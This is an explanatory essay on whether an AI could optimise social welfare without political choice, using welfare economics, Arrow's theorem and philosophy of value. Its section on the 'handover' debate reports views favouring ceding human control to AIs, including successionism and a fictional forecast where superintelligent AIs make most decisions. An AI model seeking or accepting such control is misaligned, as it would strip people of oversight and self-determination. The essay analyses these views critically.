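# Whether an AI System Can Optimise Social Welfare Without Political Choice

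## What it means to optimise social welfare

To optimise is to search a set of options for the one that does best on a stated measure. A delivery firm, for example, may optimise its routes for distance. To optimise social welfare is to search the policies open to a government for the one under which people's lives, taken together, go best. Most of the difficulty lies in combining the effects on different people into one judgment. A policy that suits farmers may hurt commuters, and judging it overall requires deciding how much one group's gain counts against the other's loss.

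Economists have studied how to optimise social welfare since well before computers. An AI system that forecasts well and searches through millions of options might seem able to calculate which policies maximise welfare better than a parliament could, and to do so without politics because it belongs to no party. Whether it could depends on the inputs to the calculation.

### The parts of an optimisation problem

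A town council might have an empty site by the river and three options for it, a factory, a wetland or housing. It has predictions of how each would affect jobs, floods and rents. It also has constraints, such as the budget or a law against evicting the neighbours, which rule out options before any scoring. Finally, it needs an objective function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. The optimiser then searches for the option with the highest-scoring predicted outcome.

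Data and computing power help a great deal with options and predictions. A search program can find site plans that no councillor thought of, and a better flood model can forecast floods more accurately. Data can settle some constraints but not others. Surveyors can find out whether the ground will bear a factory. Data can show how many households a law against evictions protects, but not whether the town should have that law. The objective function needs something like an exchange rate between floods and rents, which a better flood model does not provide.

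The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have built a theory of AI on this division. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats AI as an improvement in prediction, and reserves the word "judgment" for what people do when nobody can describe the objective function well enough to code it. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2019) describes judgment as the effort of working out the payoff in each possible state of the world. A bank can predict card fraud very accurately and still not know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with letting a thief through.

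In the 2018 model, better prediction raises the returns to some kinds of judgment and lowers the returns to others, so human judgment need not become more valuable as prediction gets cheaper. People in the model also hand some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved the result. The theory concerns a single decision-maker, such as a bank that loses its own money when it misjudges the cost of insulting a customer. A government's decisions have payoffs for many people, who may still disagree about those payoffs after each has thought hard about them.

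The exchange rates between aims are easy to overlook once they are written into a formula as weights, the numbers that set how much one aim, or one person's well-being, counts against another. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) discusses a score for simulated economic planners that adds up eleven components, among them unmet essential demand, corruption, environmental damage and administrative cost. No evidence establishes that one unit of corruption is as bad as one unit of pollution, and drawing the weights at random, as the benchmark does, does not solve that problem. The paper also questions whether rights belong in such a total. If rights are limits rather than goods to trade, an evaluator should first exclude every outcome that violates them and then compare the rest.

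### The social welfare function

An objective function for a whole society is called a social welfare function. It turns facts about each person's well-being or preferences into one ranking or score. Economists commonly write it as

W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x))

where x is the state of society under some policy, U₁(x) is a number for how well person 1's life goes in that state (economists call the number "utility"), and so on up to the last person, n. W is the rule that combines the numbers. An online textbook, in the AI Safety Book's *Social Welfare Functions*, presents such functions as a possible support for decision-making by beneficial AI systems.

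Early welfare economists freely made interpersonal comparisons, that is, judgements that one person gains more than another loses or is better off than another. In the 1930s a younger group gave up these comparisons because they seemed impossible to test by experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, this left the group with very little to say about real policies. In 1938 Abram Bergson, then a graduate student at Harvard, proposed stating the necessary value judgements precisely, as a function. Paul Samuelson, a fellow student, clarified and defended the proposal in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), and economists now call it the Bergson–Samuelson social welfare function.

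Neither Bergson nor Samuelson said which function was the right one. Samuelson wrote that "any possible opinion is admissible" about its shape. An economist could work out what followed from a value judgement without sharing it. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, defend Bergson and Samuelson against critics who thought that later theorems had refuted them, but call the function useless for making policy decisions because Bergson and Samuelson left its mathematical form open. They think that theories of fair allocation can supply that form. Computer scientists who want to run such a function have to specify its form. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), a paper on finding rules for groups of AI agents by automated search, takes from Bergson and Samuelson the lesson that any specific formula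 requires value judgements.

Writing social welfare as W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)) already makes one such judgement, that only well-being counts, before anyone chooses a formula for W. A forest adds nothing to the score if it affects nobody's well-being, and neither does respecting a right if violating it would make nobody worse off. People who think that forests or rights matter in themselves will object to this form whatever W is.

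### A town with three policies

Suppose a town has three groups of equal size, A, B and C, and must adopt one of three policies. The numbers give each group's well-being under each policy, assuming perfect forecasts.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Ecology | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Liberty | 30 | 35 | 45 |

The least controversial way to compare policies is the Pareto test, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change passes if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off; economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. The attraction is that the test needs no interpersonal comparison. Nobody has to say whether ten points for A matter more than ten points for B. Here is what each change of policy would do in the town:

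| Move | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth to Ecology | −40 | +40 | −20 |
| Ecology to Liberty | −30 | −15 | +25 |
| Liberty to Growth | +70 | −25 | −5 |

Every row has a plus and a minus. Reversing a change flips the signs, so the three reverse changes also have losers. All six possible changes therefore fail the Pareto test, which leaves the three policies unranked. Most changes in public policy also hurt some people and benefit others, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Pareto principle "generally silent" about them. The obvious next steps do not settle the matter either. In majority votes between pairs of these policies, each policy loses to one of the others. Adding the numbers, multiplying them and looking only at the lowest one favour three different policies.

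In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to extend the Pareto test without reintroducing comparisons between people's welfare. Kaldor's version counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, and Hicks's does so if the losers could not have paid the winners to give it up. Either test can rank one situation both above and below another. Neither requires the compensation to be paid. If the winners do pay, everybody gains and the ordinary Pareto test is enough. Otherwise the losers are worse off, and the fact that they could have been compensated does little to justify their loss. The tests also favour the rich, who can offer more money for what they want. Cost-benefit analysts still commonly use a closely related test, which adds up what people are willing to pay.

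A constraint can also be used to select a policy. Suppose the council decides that no group may fall below 15. That rules out Growth, which leaves B at 10. Raising the floor to 25 also rules out Ecology, which leaves C at 20, so only Liberty remains. Nobody has weighed one group against another, but whoever set the floor at 25 rather than 15 chose the policy.

### Two senses of "zero-sum"

The town's total well-being is 150 under Growth, 130 under Ecology and 110 under Liberty. Its conflict is therefore not zero-sum in the strict sense, in which one side's gain equals the other side's loss, though people often describe such conflicts that way. The move from Growth to Ecology is zero-sum between A and B alone, since A loses 40 points and B gains 40, but C also loses 20. Adding up these totals assumes that a point for A is worth as much as a point for B, which is an interpersonal comparison.

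In the looser sense, a conflict is zero-sum when no Pareto improvement is possible. The town's conflict is zero-sum in this sense, and establishing this requires no comparison between groups.

The difference matters because a standard reply to claims of zero-sum conflict is that technology increases the total to be shared. That is a good reply to the strict claim, but it can miss the loose one entirely. Growth produces 40 more points than Liberty, yet B ends up 25 points worse off.

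A stronger version of the reply is that whether a Pareto improvement exists depends on the available options, and a powerful optimiser is good at finding new ones. Suppose it designs a cheaper form of Ecology that yields 60, 50 and 35 points for A, B and C. Nobody has any reason to keep the old Ecology, and the town is better off for having the machine. But A and C would still lose by leaving Growth for the new plan, and C would lose by leaving Liberty. To leave nobody worse off than under any of the three original policies, a plan would have to give A at least 100, B at least 50 and C at least 45, a total of at least 195 points, when the best existing total is 150. Technology might make such a plan possible some day, but it would probably make several possible at once, some better for A and some for B, and the town would then argue over which to adopt.

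### Why people hope for a neutral optimiser

The case for having an AI system optimise social welfare begins with the motives of the politicians who do the job now. They want to keep their seats, and some want a well-paid job afterwards, so they may put their own interests first. Many citizens suspect that they do. The OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026) reports on a 2025 survey in 33 member countries, most of them rich democracies, in which only a modest share of respondents believed in the integrity of individual politicians. While 39% thought the government would be likely to change a policy that most people opposed, 41% thought it unlikely. On balancing the interests of present and future generations, 34% were confident that their government does so adequately and 44% were not.

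These figures record perceptions and do not prove wrongdoing. The last figure is also ambiguous. The OECD acknowledges that there is no straightforward answer to how a government should weigh the interests of different generations, so some of the 44% may see the current balance as corrupt and want an honest one, while others may simply want a different balance.

Voters may also be poorly informed, since learning enough to vote well takes time and one vote rarely changes anything. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a US opinion survey, found that many Americans struggle to work out which information is true, and that 40% say policymakers rarely or never base their decisions on facts. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a poll of 5,154 US adults, led by researchers at the university in the summer of 2026. In that poll, 59% said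 they understood the basics of how AI works, but when respondents judged whether twelve statements about AI were accurate, they got 48% right on average, and random guessing would get about half. AI is only one subject, and a new one, but voters would need to understand it before handing a government's decisions to an AI.

The strongest part of the case concerns waste. If the town stood at 25, 8 and 18 today because a bridge contract went to the mayor's cousin and nobody checked the drainage plan, then Growth, Ecology and Liberty would each make all three groups better off. A machine that only exposed such waste would not have to weigh A's well-being against B's. Many specialists in public economics once wanted their profession to do only this work, using the Pareto test to find and denounce inefficiency. This approach is sound within its limits, and it may achieve a lot in a badly run town.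 But although everyone would agree to leave 25, 8 and 18, they would disagree about which of the three alternatives to choose.

Chatbots have made the hope more vivid. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, drawing on more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, found that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, though only about 34% trust the companies that make the chatbots. In comments reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026), the philosopher Jeff Sebo says that chatbots are patient and always available, while politicians often seem distant and self-interested. He adds that chatbots can also seem neutral even when their answers express a view that others would contest.

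Some people who build AI expect it to do much more than advise. *Handing over humanity*, a critical essay by Teslo (2026), reports that many in San Francisco regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes available. By contrast, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies and their leaders know such a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. On either account, what the machine would optimise is a practical question.

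### Three questions, often run together

Someone who proposes a machine that optimises social welfare without politics may be claiming that its objective involves no values, that nobody has to impose the objective on anyone, or that the machine would choose better than people do. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

A normative judgement is a claim about what is good or ought to be done. Mongin's *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* distinguishes evaluative statements from actual value judgements, and a similar distinction applies to objective functions. A program can report that Growth has the highest total in the town without anybody endorsing totals as the measure of a good policy, but the council does endorse that measure if it adopts Growth because it has the highest total.

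Whether the choice of objective is political is a separate question. A political choice here means a binding decision for people who disagree, made by someone with power over them, with or without a vote. A philosopher who argues that the worst-off should come first makes a normative judgement but binds nobody. If A, B and C all agreed on how to weigh their interests, the town's objective would still be entirely normative, but adopting it would hardly be political. A choice can also be political when people disagree only about facts, as when a council must pick one of two rival flood forecasts and build the wall accordingly, binding residents who dispute the forecast.

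A machine could still make a normative, political decision more wisely than the mayor would. But choosing well might mean picking a good objective or having the standing to pick one for other people, and the public seems to treat these differently. In the Collective Intelligence Project's research, as CleanTechnica reports it, 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, but only 3.7% were willing to let it make the actual choice. American polls show similar reluctance. YouGov found that 63% would never trust AI to make political decisions, and in the Rutgers survey fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision, unsupervised, on matters such as parole, loans or priority for a medical procedure.

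## The philosophical argument that an objective must be chosen

The case against a machine that optimises welfare without politics fits into four premises:

1. An optimiser needs a ranking of outcomes.
2. Facts alone do not supply one.
3. People disagree about the ranking.
4. To settle such a disagreement in a way that binds everyone is political.

If all four premises are true, somebody made a political choice before the AI system started work, even if nobody noticed. But a person can accept some of the premises and reject others, and the premises need different kinds of support. A survey could establish whether people disagree, but philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether facts can supply a ranking.

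### What an optimiser needs

The economist Maximilian Kasy starts from how the technology works. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, takes from a leading textbook the idea that an AI system selects whatever action it expects to do best on a performance measure, and then writes down the measure that each main branch of machine learning uses. An image classifier minimises its average error. A program that places advertisements by trial and error maximises clicks. For decisions about people, such as whom to lend to, a typical objective is

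E[h(X) · (Y − c)]

where X is what the lender knows about an applicant, h(X) is 1 if the program approves the loan and 0 if it refuses, Y is the outcome (here, whether the applicant repays), c is a threshold, and E means the average over future applicants. The program cannot see Y in advance, so it predicts Y from X and approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least c. More data improve the prediction. They do not determine c, which says how likely repayment must be before a loan is worth making. A bank can work out c from its profits and losses. Courts also use such predictions when they set bail, and there the corresponding number says how great a risk of crime justifies keeping someone in jail before trial. No court record contains that number.

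Some useful programs don't need a full ranking. One kind only lists the options that no other option beats on every aim, which in the town would be all three policies. A chatbot is a better counterexample, because it will usually say which policy the town should adopt, although nobody gave it a formula for weighing group A against group B. If its answers to many such questions are consistent, they imply weights that its training produced without anyone stating them. Otherwise, the chatbot may be giving good advice, but it isn't optimising anything. The premise therefore holds in a narrower form. An optimiser that ends with one policy needs a ranking complete enough to put one option on top, but nobody needs to have written that ranking down.

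### Whether facts can supply the ranking

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. The same gap exists in the town, where residents could be certain of every number in the table and still disagree about how to combine them. Someone who prefers the highest total need not be mistaken about how B's life goes under Growth. The numbers themselves also depend on values, because saying how well a life goes requires deciding what makes a life good.

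More data would not remove the need to choose an objective, because data about society often depend on earlier choices, as the computer scientist Rainer Rehak points out in *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025). Rehak gives the example of predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen. If the forecasts took account of the money lost as well as the type and place of past crimes, the main business and financial districts would become the hot spots, though neither version need contain an error. Similarly, a city that measures air pollution has to decide which sizes of particle to count and whether to put the sensors in parks or next to kindergartens.

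Rehak concludes that no system built on data can be neutral or objective. The examples do not support so broad a claim, since a sensor beside a kindergarten can still measure the air there accurately. They do show that it is risky to derive a system's objective from data, because what looks like a finding may be the preference of whoever collected the data. Using surveys of what people want also requires somebody to decide whose answers count and how to combine them.

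### Disagreement and how to settle it

Kasy supports the claim that people disagree by pointing to their conflicting interests. An AI system maximises one objective, but the members of a society have many, so its choices almost always create winners and losers.

People with divided interests can still agree about the ranking. If everyone in the town believed in adding up well-being, B would lose by the move to Growth and would still agree that Growth ranked first. People are rarely so detached, and even detached people may disagree. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) the philosopher John Rawls listed reasons for such disagreement, which he called the burdens of judgment: evidence is complex, moral concepts are vague, and people weigh considerations differently because they have lived different lives. Rawls expected free people who reason carefully and in good faith to go on disagreeing about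 the deepest questions. That seems right for the balance between growth and ecological stability, but nearly everybody agrees on many smaller questions, so this premise has to be checked case by case.

The last premise is close to true by definition, since binding people who disagree is what makes a choice political. The way to avoid a political choice is to bind no one. A country with many religions doesn't have to pick one, and two towns can adopt different policies. Much disagreement can be left unsettled like this, perhaps more than supporters of central planning tend to think. But some policies have to be shared, such as flood control on a river with people living on both banks, or taxes, which would be donations if each person could decline them. Even a rule that leaves a matter to individuals binds those who wanted a common policy.

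Kasy draws a stronger conclusion, that only democratic control can resolve the social issues AI raises. This control would cover both the objectives and the data and computing infrastructure behind them, which Kasy calls the means of prediction. The four premises do not establish this conclusion, because a king who sets the weights alone makes a political choice just as a parliament does. The case for democracy needs a further premise, such as that whoever controls the objective will otherwise serve themselves, or that people have a right to a say in decisions that bind them. Both are plausible, but neither follows from how optimisers work.

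### Rehak on "apolitical optimisation"

Rehak argues against the idea that AI can produce "apolitical" and "unideological" solutions to problems such as world hunger or dangerous roads, using three examples in rising order of difficulty.

In the easiest case, a factory uses AI to predict when machines will fail. Sensors record vibration and sound, the software detects anomalies, and engineers replace a part before it breaks and damages nearby parts. Rehak accepts that this needs little social negotiation, because hardly anyone objects to the goal or the method.

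Another example is a school that uses AI to improve pupils' learning, a goal almost everyone shares. But the method might involve adjusting each child's path through the material and processing extensive data on behaviour, progress and friendships. Parents and teachers disagree about how much of that is acceptable, and about what a teacher is for. An optimiser given only the agreed goal would treat every possible method as permissible.

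Proposals to use AI for "better" political or managerial decisions do not specify a goal. People disagree about what separates good political decisions from bad ones, sometimes giving contradictory answers, and the word "better" hides these differences. Rehak argues that people have to negotiate an objective function before any software can optimise, and that this negotiation is politics. Rehak calls the reasoning of believers in apolitical optimisation circular because they expect the machine to produce the agreement it needs before it can start.

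With the factory example, Rehak concedes that optimisation can go ahead without a political dispute where people already agree on the goal and the method. Plenty of government work may be like this, such as scheduling repairs to water pumps. How much work qualifies depends on how broadly each problem is defined. In another of Rehak's examples, AI reduces the energy that data centres spend on cooling. Tuning the cooling causes no dispute by itself, but the savings can make additional data centres profitable, so total energy use may rise anyway and people living near the new data centres might object.

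Rehak overstates the need for negotiation. An optimiser needs somebody to specify its objective, but nobody has to negotiate it. A dictator can impose one, and Soviet planners worked to their own preferences. The circularity objection applies only to people who promise that the machine's answer will be above politics and so acceptable to all sides. Rehak asks why an AI system that calculated a car-free city as "optimal" would seem more objective than a politician who said the same. Drivers would want to know who had set the priorities, and the political argument about cars would resume.

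### If the right ranking is a fact

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, there may be a true ranking of outcomes, and a capable AI might discover it as it might discover a proof. Hume's gap between ordinary facts and moral ones would remain, but the AI could learn both, so the objective would be found rather than chosen. Realists can also cite slavery, which was wrong even when people defended it. An AI that recognised this in 1700 could have given its defenders good moral advice.

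Critics of technocracy usually give this reply less respect than it deserves. Nobody has refuted moral realism, and many philosophers accept it. The practical difficulty is recognising a correct moral answer. When an AI system proves a theorem, others can check the proof using steps they already accept. Moral arguments usually start from intuitions about cases, and people dispute those intuitions too. Suppose one system reports that the worst-off come first and another reports that only total welfare matters. The town would need a test to tell which system had found the truth and which had absorbed its makers' opinions, and any test would probably rest on judgments that one side rejects.

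Even if the town had such a test, somebody would still have to impose the result on residents who did not believe it. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), calls it a fallacy to infer that a person who knows best may rule. Abolitionists were right about slavery, but Parliament still had to pass an Act in 1833 over slaveholders' opposition, so their victory was a political decision as well as moral progress. The realist therefore has a good answer to the charge that the objective is arbitrary, but a much weaker one to the claim that adopting it is political.

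### Goods that nearly everyone wants

One can also try to build the objective from things that hardly anybody rejects. Health is the obvious candidate. People with very different ideas of a good life all do better without malaria, so a machine that reduced disease would not seem to favour any of those ideas.

With a shared list of goods, as with the Pareto test, we can condemn plain waste, such as a corrupt hospital, without assigning any weights. But the list isn't enough when the goods compete. Everybody wants fewer deaths on the road, and a speed limit of 20 kilometres an hour on every motorway would prevent many. Hardly anyone proposes it, because people also value their time. They disagree about how much time to give up for more safety. The same problem can arise within a single good such as health, when a hospital must choose between a long extension of one patient's life and short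 extensions for ten others.

Agreement on a goal may also hide disagreement about method, as in Rehak's school. Few aims have had wider support than the eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared complete in 1980. In the last years of the campaign in South Asia, some vaccinators used force on people who refused. Even if they were right to do so, the shared wish to end smallpox did not settle whether force was justified.

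### Leaving it to experts

Democracies already let unelected specialists make decisions that shift large sums of money. Central banks set interest rates, which help savers at the expense of borrowers or the reverse, and many economists think they do it better than politicians facing an election. One reply is therefore that if a committee of economists can have this power, a more competent AI system could have it as well.

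The comparison with central banks is a good one, but it supports only a limited kind of delegation. In Britain, the law gives the Bank of England the aim of price stability, the government sets the inflation target, and the Bank chooses the interest rate it expects will meet the target. Politicians still choose the objective, and they can rewrite the law if they dislike the results.

The US Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices, without specifying how many jobs to give up to lower inflation by a percentage point. The Federal Reserve chose its own 2% inflation target in 2012. Its experts make value trade-offs, but within a mandate that Congress wrote and could withdraw. An AI system in charge of "social welfare" would have a mandate with almost no limits. The legislature would either have to specify the weights for everything, which is the political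 work that delegation was supposed to avoid, or leave them vague and let the system set them. People might accept that kind of discretion over interest rates but not over everything at once.

### Spreading confidence over several moral theories

A more technical reply is that, because nobody knows which moral theory is right, the system should assign each theory a degree of confidence, rate every option according to each theory, and choose the option with the highest confidence-weighted average. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of this in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), at least for theories whose verdicts share a scale. The method is attractive for one person facing a hard decision, because it rejects an option that is slightly better on one view and monstrous on another, as it probably should.

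The difficulty is choosing a scale for the scores. Suppose the town council is 40% confident that only total well-being matters and 60% confident that only the worst-off group matters. The table gives the weighted scores, first using the total and then using the average per group (the total divided by three).

| Policy | Total | Lowest group | Score using totals | Score using averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
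| Growth | 150 | 10 | 66 | 26 |
| Ecology | 130 | 20 | 64 | 29 |
| Liberty | 110 | 30 | 62 | 33 |

The council chooses Growth when it uses totals and Liberty when it uses averages. Dividing the totals by three should not change its decision, because with a fixed population the total and the average are the same moral theory in different units and rank the three policies identically.

For theories without a common scale, MacAskill and colleagues propose stretching or shrinking each theory's scores until all the theories have the same spread, so that none dominates by using large numbers. In the town, this favours Liberty. The rule is reasonable, but it depends on a judgment about how to treat rival theories fairly, and other rules are possible. The council must also find a basis for its 40% confidence. A resident who is 90% confident in totals will ask why the council's doubts should govern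 the town, so people who disagreed about outcomes will now disagree about how confident to be in each theory.

### Options with no common measure

All these replies assume that a complete ranking exists and that the difficulty is finding it or agreeing on it. Some philosophers doubt that it exists. They call two options incommensurable when no common measure captures the value of both. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), uses the word for two options when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

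The riverside site illustrates the standard argument that two options can be unequal even when neither is better. A councillor compares a wetland with new housing and, after long thought, judges neither better. Somebody then offers to add a bench to the wetland, which would make it slightly better than before. If the plain wetland and the housing were exactly equal, the wetland with the bench would be better than the housing. But few people would let a bench settle the matter, and the councillor still judges neither option better. The plain wetland and the housing were therefore not equal.

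The philosopher Ruth Chang believes that such options can nevertheless be compared. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems the greater artist, and they don't seem exactly equal. But Mozart is clearly greater than a dreadful sculptor. If that sculptor improved by tiny steps until the work was as good as Michelangelo's, it would be odd for any one step to make the sculptor and Mozart impossible to compare, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Chang says that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

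An objective function cannot represent parity, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The housing's score cannot equal both the score of the wetland and the score of the wetland with a bench, since those two must differ. The program will therefore report a winner or an exact tie where, on Chang's view, there is neither.

John Broome argues instead that "better than" is vague in such cases, as "bald" is vague for a man with some hair. Others suspect that one option really is better but people can't tell which. A single score is safe only on this last view, and even then someone has to find the right one. On the other views, a program would represent the options more accurately if it used many sets of weights and ranked one option above another only when all the sets agreed. This would often leave several options to choose from. Chang suggests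 that people in this position can commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a reason for it. A town does something similar when it commits itself to being a place with a wetland, normally through its council.

### The handover debate

In October 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published "Against Against Handover". Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI: 'Handoverism'* that Alexander separates two ideas that critics tend to merge. Successionists want AI to replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. Handoverists put human interests first, but think the best way to serve those interests may be to give control to aligned AIs, meaning roughly AIs with the goals people want them to have. Alexander finds this second view plausible. Parekh reports that the top vision is a godlike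 AI that humans ask to arrange the world as it sees fit.

The distinction is useful, but the phrase "human interests" leaves open the hard question of how to weigh one person's interests against another's. The interests of A, B and C favour different policies, so a system aligned with all three still has to weigh them. If some people ask it to arrange things as it sees fit, it will still pursue an objective, the one its training gave it, and their decision will also bind everyone who would not have agreed to ask.

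*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), comes closest in this debate to the realist reply. It argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reason about ethics and change their values as a result, once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. This is better than freezing the values of 2026 into a machine, since doing so with the values of 1700 would have looked bad. But reflection has to start from some values and some standard of good argument, and careful philosophers who start from different ones often reach different conclusions. Testing raises a further problem, because the AI might conclude, after much reflection, that people alive today should accept great hardship for the sake of later generations. Testers who fail it for that are still deciding by their present values, while testers who pass it bind everybody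 else to a conclusion that most people would reject.

What is handed over also matters. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes a handoff of trust, after which AIs could betray people and people rely on them not to, from a handoff of decisions, after which AIs decide in practice. An everyday example of the second is a programmer who gives a chatbot the general goal and accepts whatever code it suggests unless the suggestion is obviously insane. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, gives a larger example. By July 2028, an army of superintelligent AIs follows a written specification that tells it to obey an Oversight Committee, so humans are in some sense in control, but the AIs make basically all the most important decisions. The specification clearly contains a political choice, but it is less clear whether the committee could still make another. A later post, *three thoughts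 on civilisational handoff*, argues that people should maintain their own institutions in the meantime because it is likely enough that AIs would hand decisions back.

Critics have attacked even the pleasant versions. Teslo argues that they leave little room for human self-determination and, as Parekh reports, estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view. That estimate is based on a few weeks of conversations in San Francisco, not a survey. In *Rule by AI*, the blogger Koenfucius (2026) raises a related difficulty with happiness, the seemingly natural objective for an AI ruler. In a recent poll, a large majority rejected a carefree life as well-kept pets. People seem to want some say in how things go as well as good results, and a function of well-being alone may miss that, unless having a say is itself part of well-being.

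Mowshowitz also dislikes handover, but thinks that every known alternative, except not building superintelligent AI, is either worse or too unstable to last. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, wants humans to stay in control with the help of AI monitoring. Mowshowitz says that this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak does not know how to set one. If Mowshowitz is right, the defence of handover is that it is the least bad option left, which is a claim about danger. That claim is compatible with every premise of the argument about objectives.

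In November, the news site Axios reported that many inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that AI must be "governed by legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026) disputes this statement in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. Lovely also objects that nobody voted to build machines that could replace people, and thinks voters would refuse if asked. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts Amodei's denial and cites more explicit statements by other leaders at the company.

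## Theorems about combining people's rankings

If an AI system is to be under democratic control, its objective should presumably come from the people who will live with the results. The simplest way to get that objective is to ask everyone to rank the options and then combine the rankings into one. This doesn't require comparing one person's gain with another's loss, and a computer can do the combining. Social choice theory studies methods of combining rankings, and its best-known results are proofs that no method has all the properties people would want.

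### A majority that goes in circles

The well-being numbers for the town's three policies imply these rankings:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Growth | Ecology | Liberty |
| B | Ecology | Liberty | Growth |
| C | Liberty | Growth | Ecology |

A and C prefer Growth to Ecology, so Growth wins that vote by two groups to one. A and B prefer Ecology to Liberty, so Ecology wins by the same margin. But B and C prefer Liberty to Growth, so Liberty beats Growth. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each group's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

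No policy here is the majority's best, so an optimiser cannot find one. The council can reach a decision by voting in rounds, but the order of the rounds determines the result. If Growth first meets Ecology and the winner then meets Liberty, Liberty wins. Starting with Ecology against Liberty produces Growth, and starting with Liberty against Growth produces Ecology. Whoever sets the agenda, whether a clerk or a program, can therefore get any of the three policies chosen, even when every vote is counted correctly.

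Political scientists have found such cycles fairly rare in real elections. They are much easier to produce when people vote on how to share out a fixed sum. If three groups divide a budget, any division can lose to another that takes money from one group and gives it to the other two.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one rule, and another might do better. The economist Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student, approached the problem by writing down properties that a good rule should have and asking which rules have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

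1. The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking agrees.
4. The combined ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
5. Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose every preference prevails whatever the others want.

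Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are at least three options and a finite number of people, two or more.

One proof of this uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if its members get their way whenever they all agree, even if everybody else disagrees. By the third condition, the whole population is decisive. The proof then shows that smaller and smaller groups must also be decisive.

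The proof first shows that a group with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose a group can get Growth ranked above Ecology when everyone else disagrees. Suppose also that its members rank Growth first, Ecology second and Liberty third, while everyone else ranks Ecology first. The combined ranking puts Growth above Ecology because the group has that power, and Ecology above Liberty because everyone agrees on it, so it must also put Growth above Liberty. The people outside the group could have ranked Growth and Liberty either way, and by independence nobody's opinion of Ecology affects that comparison. The group therefore also decides between Growth and Liberty, and similar steps show that it decides every other pair.

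Now suppose that A, B and C are single voters with the rankings in the table, and that A and B together are decisive. Both prefer Ecology to Liberty, so the combined ranking does too. If it places Growth above Liberty, A has prevailed alone, since B and C prefer Liberty. Otherwise Growth is no higher than Liberty, and so below Ecology, which means B has prevailed alone, since A and C prefer Growth. By independence, the voter who prevailed would do so whenever people split the same way over that pair, and by the previous step that voter is decisive over every pair. The same argument shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating it leaves a group of one, who is a dictator.

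Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, reaches the same result in a different way and notes that it depends on the number of people being finite. With infinitely many people, a rule can satisfy the other conditions without an individual dictator, but this exception does not apply to a town, whose population is finite.

### Which condition to give up

Every rule for combining rankings breaks at least one of the five conditions. Majority voting breaks the second, because it can produce a cycle. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove that any rule that meets the other four conditions will, for some set of rankings, produce a cycle through every available option, leaving no clear winner.

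Relaxing the second condition slightly doesn't help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard examined rules that must be consistent about strict preferences but not about ties. These rules all give power to an oligarchy, a group whose members prevail when they agree and can each veto a ranking they oppose.

Other rules give up independence. The Borda count gives points for position, here three for first place, two for second and one for third. In the town, every policy gets six points, so all three tie. Suppose C then moves Growth up to first place and Liberty down to second. Growth now leads Ecology by seven points to six, although nobody has changed how they rank those two against each other.

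It isn't obvious that violating independence is a fault. The political scientist Gerry Mackie gives the example of the 2000 US presidential election. Independence requires the ranking of Al Gore against George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, but Nader was on the ballot and mattered to them. The more practical worry about the Borda count is cheating, since voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. Borda is said to have replied that the scheme was intended for honest people. An AI system that collected rankings from millions of people would face the same problem once they learned how it counted them.

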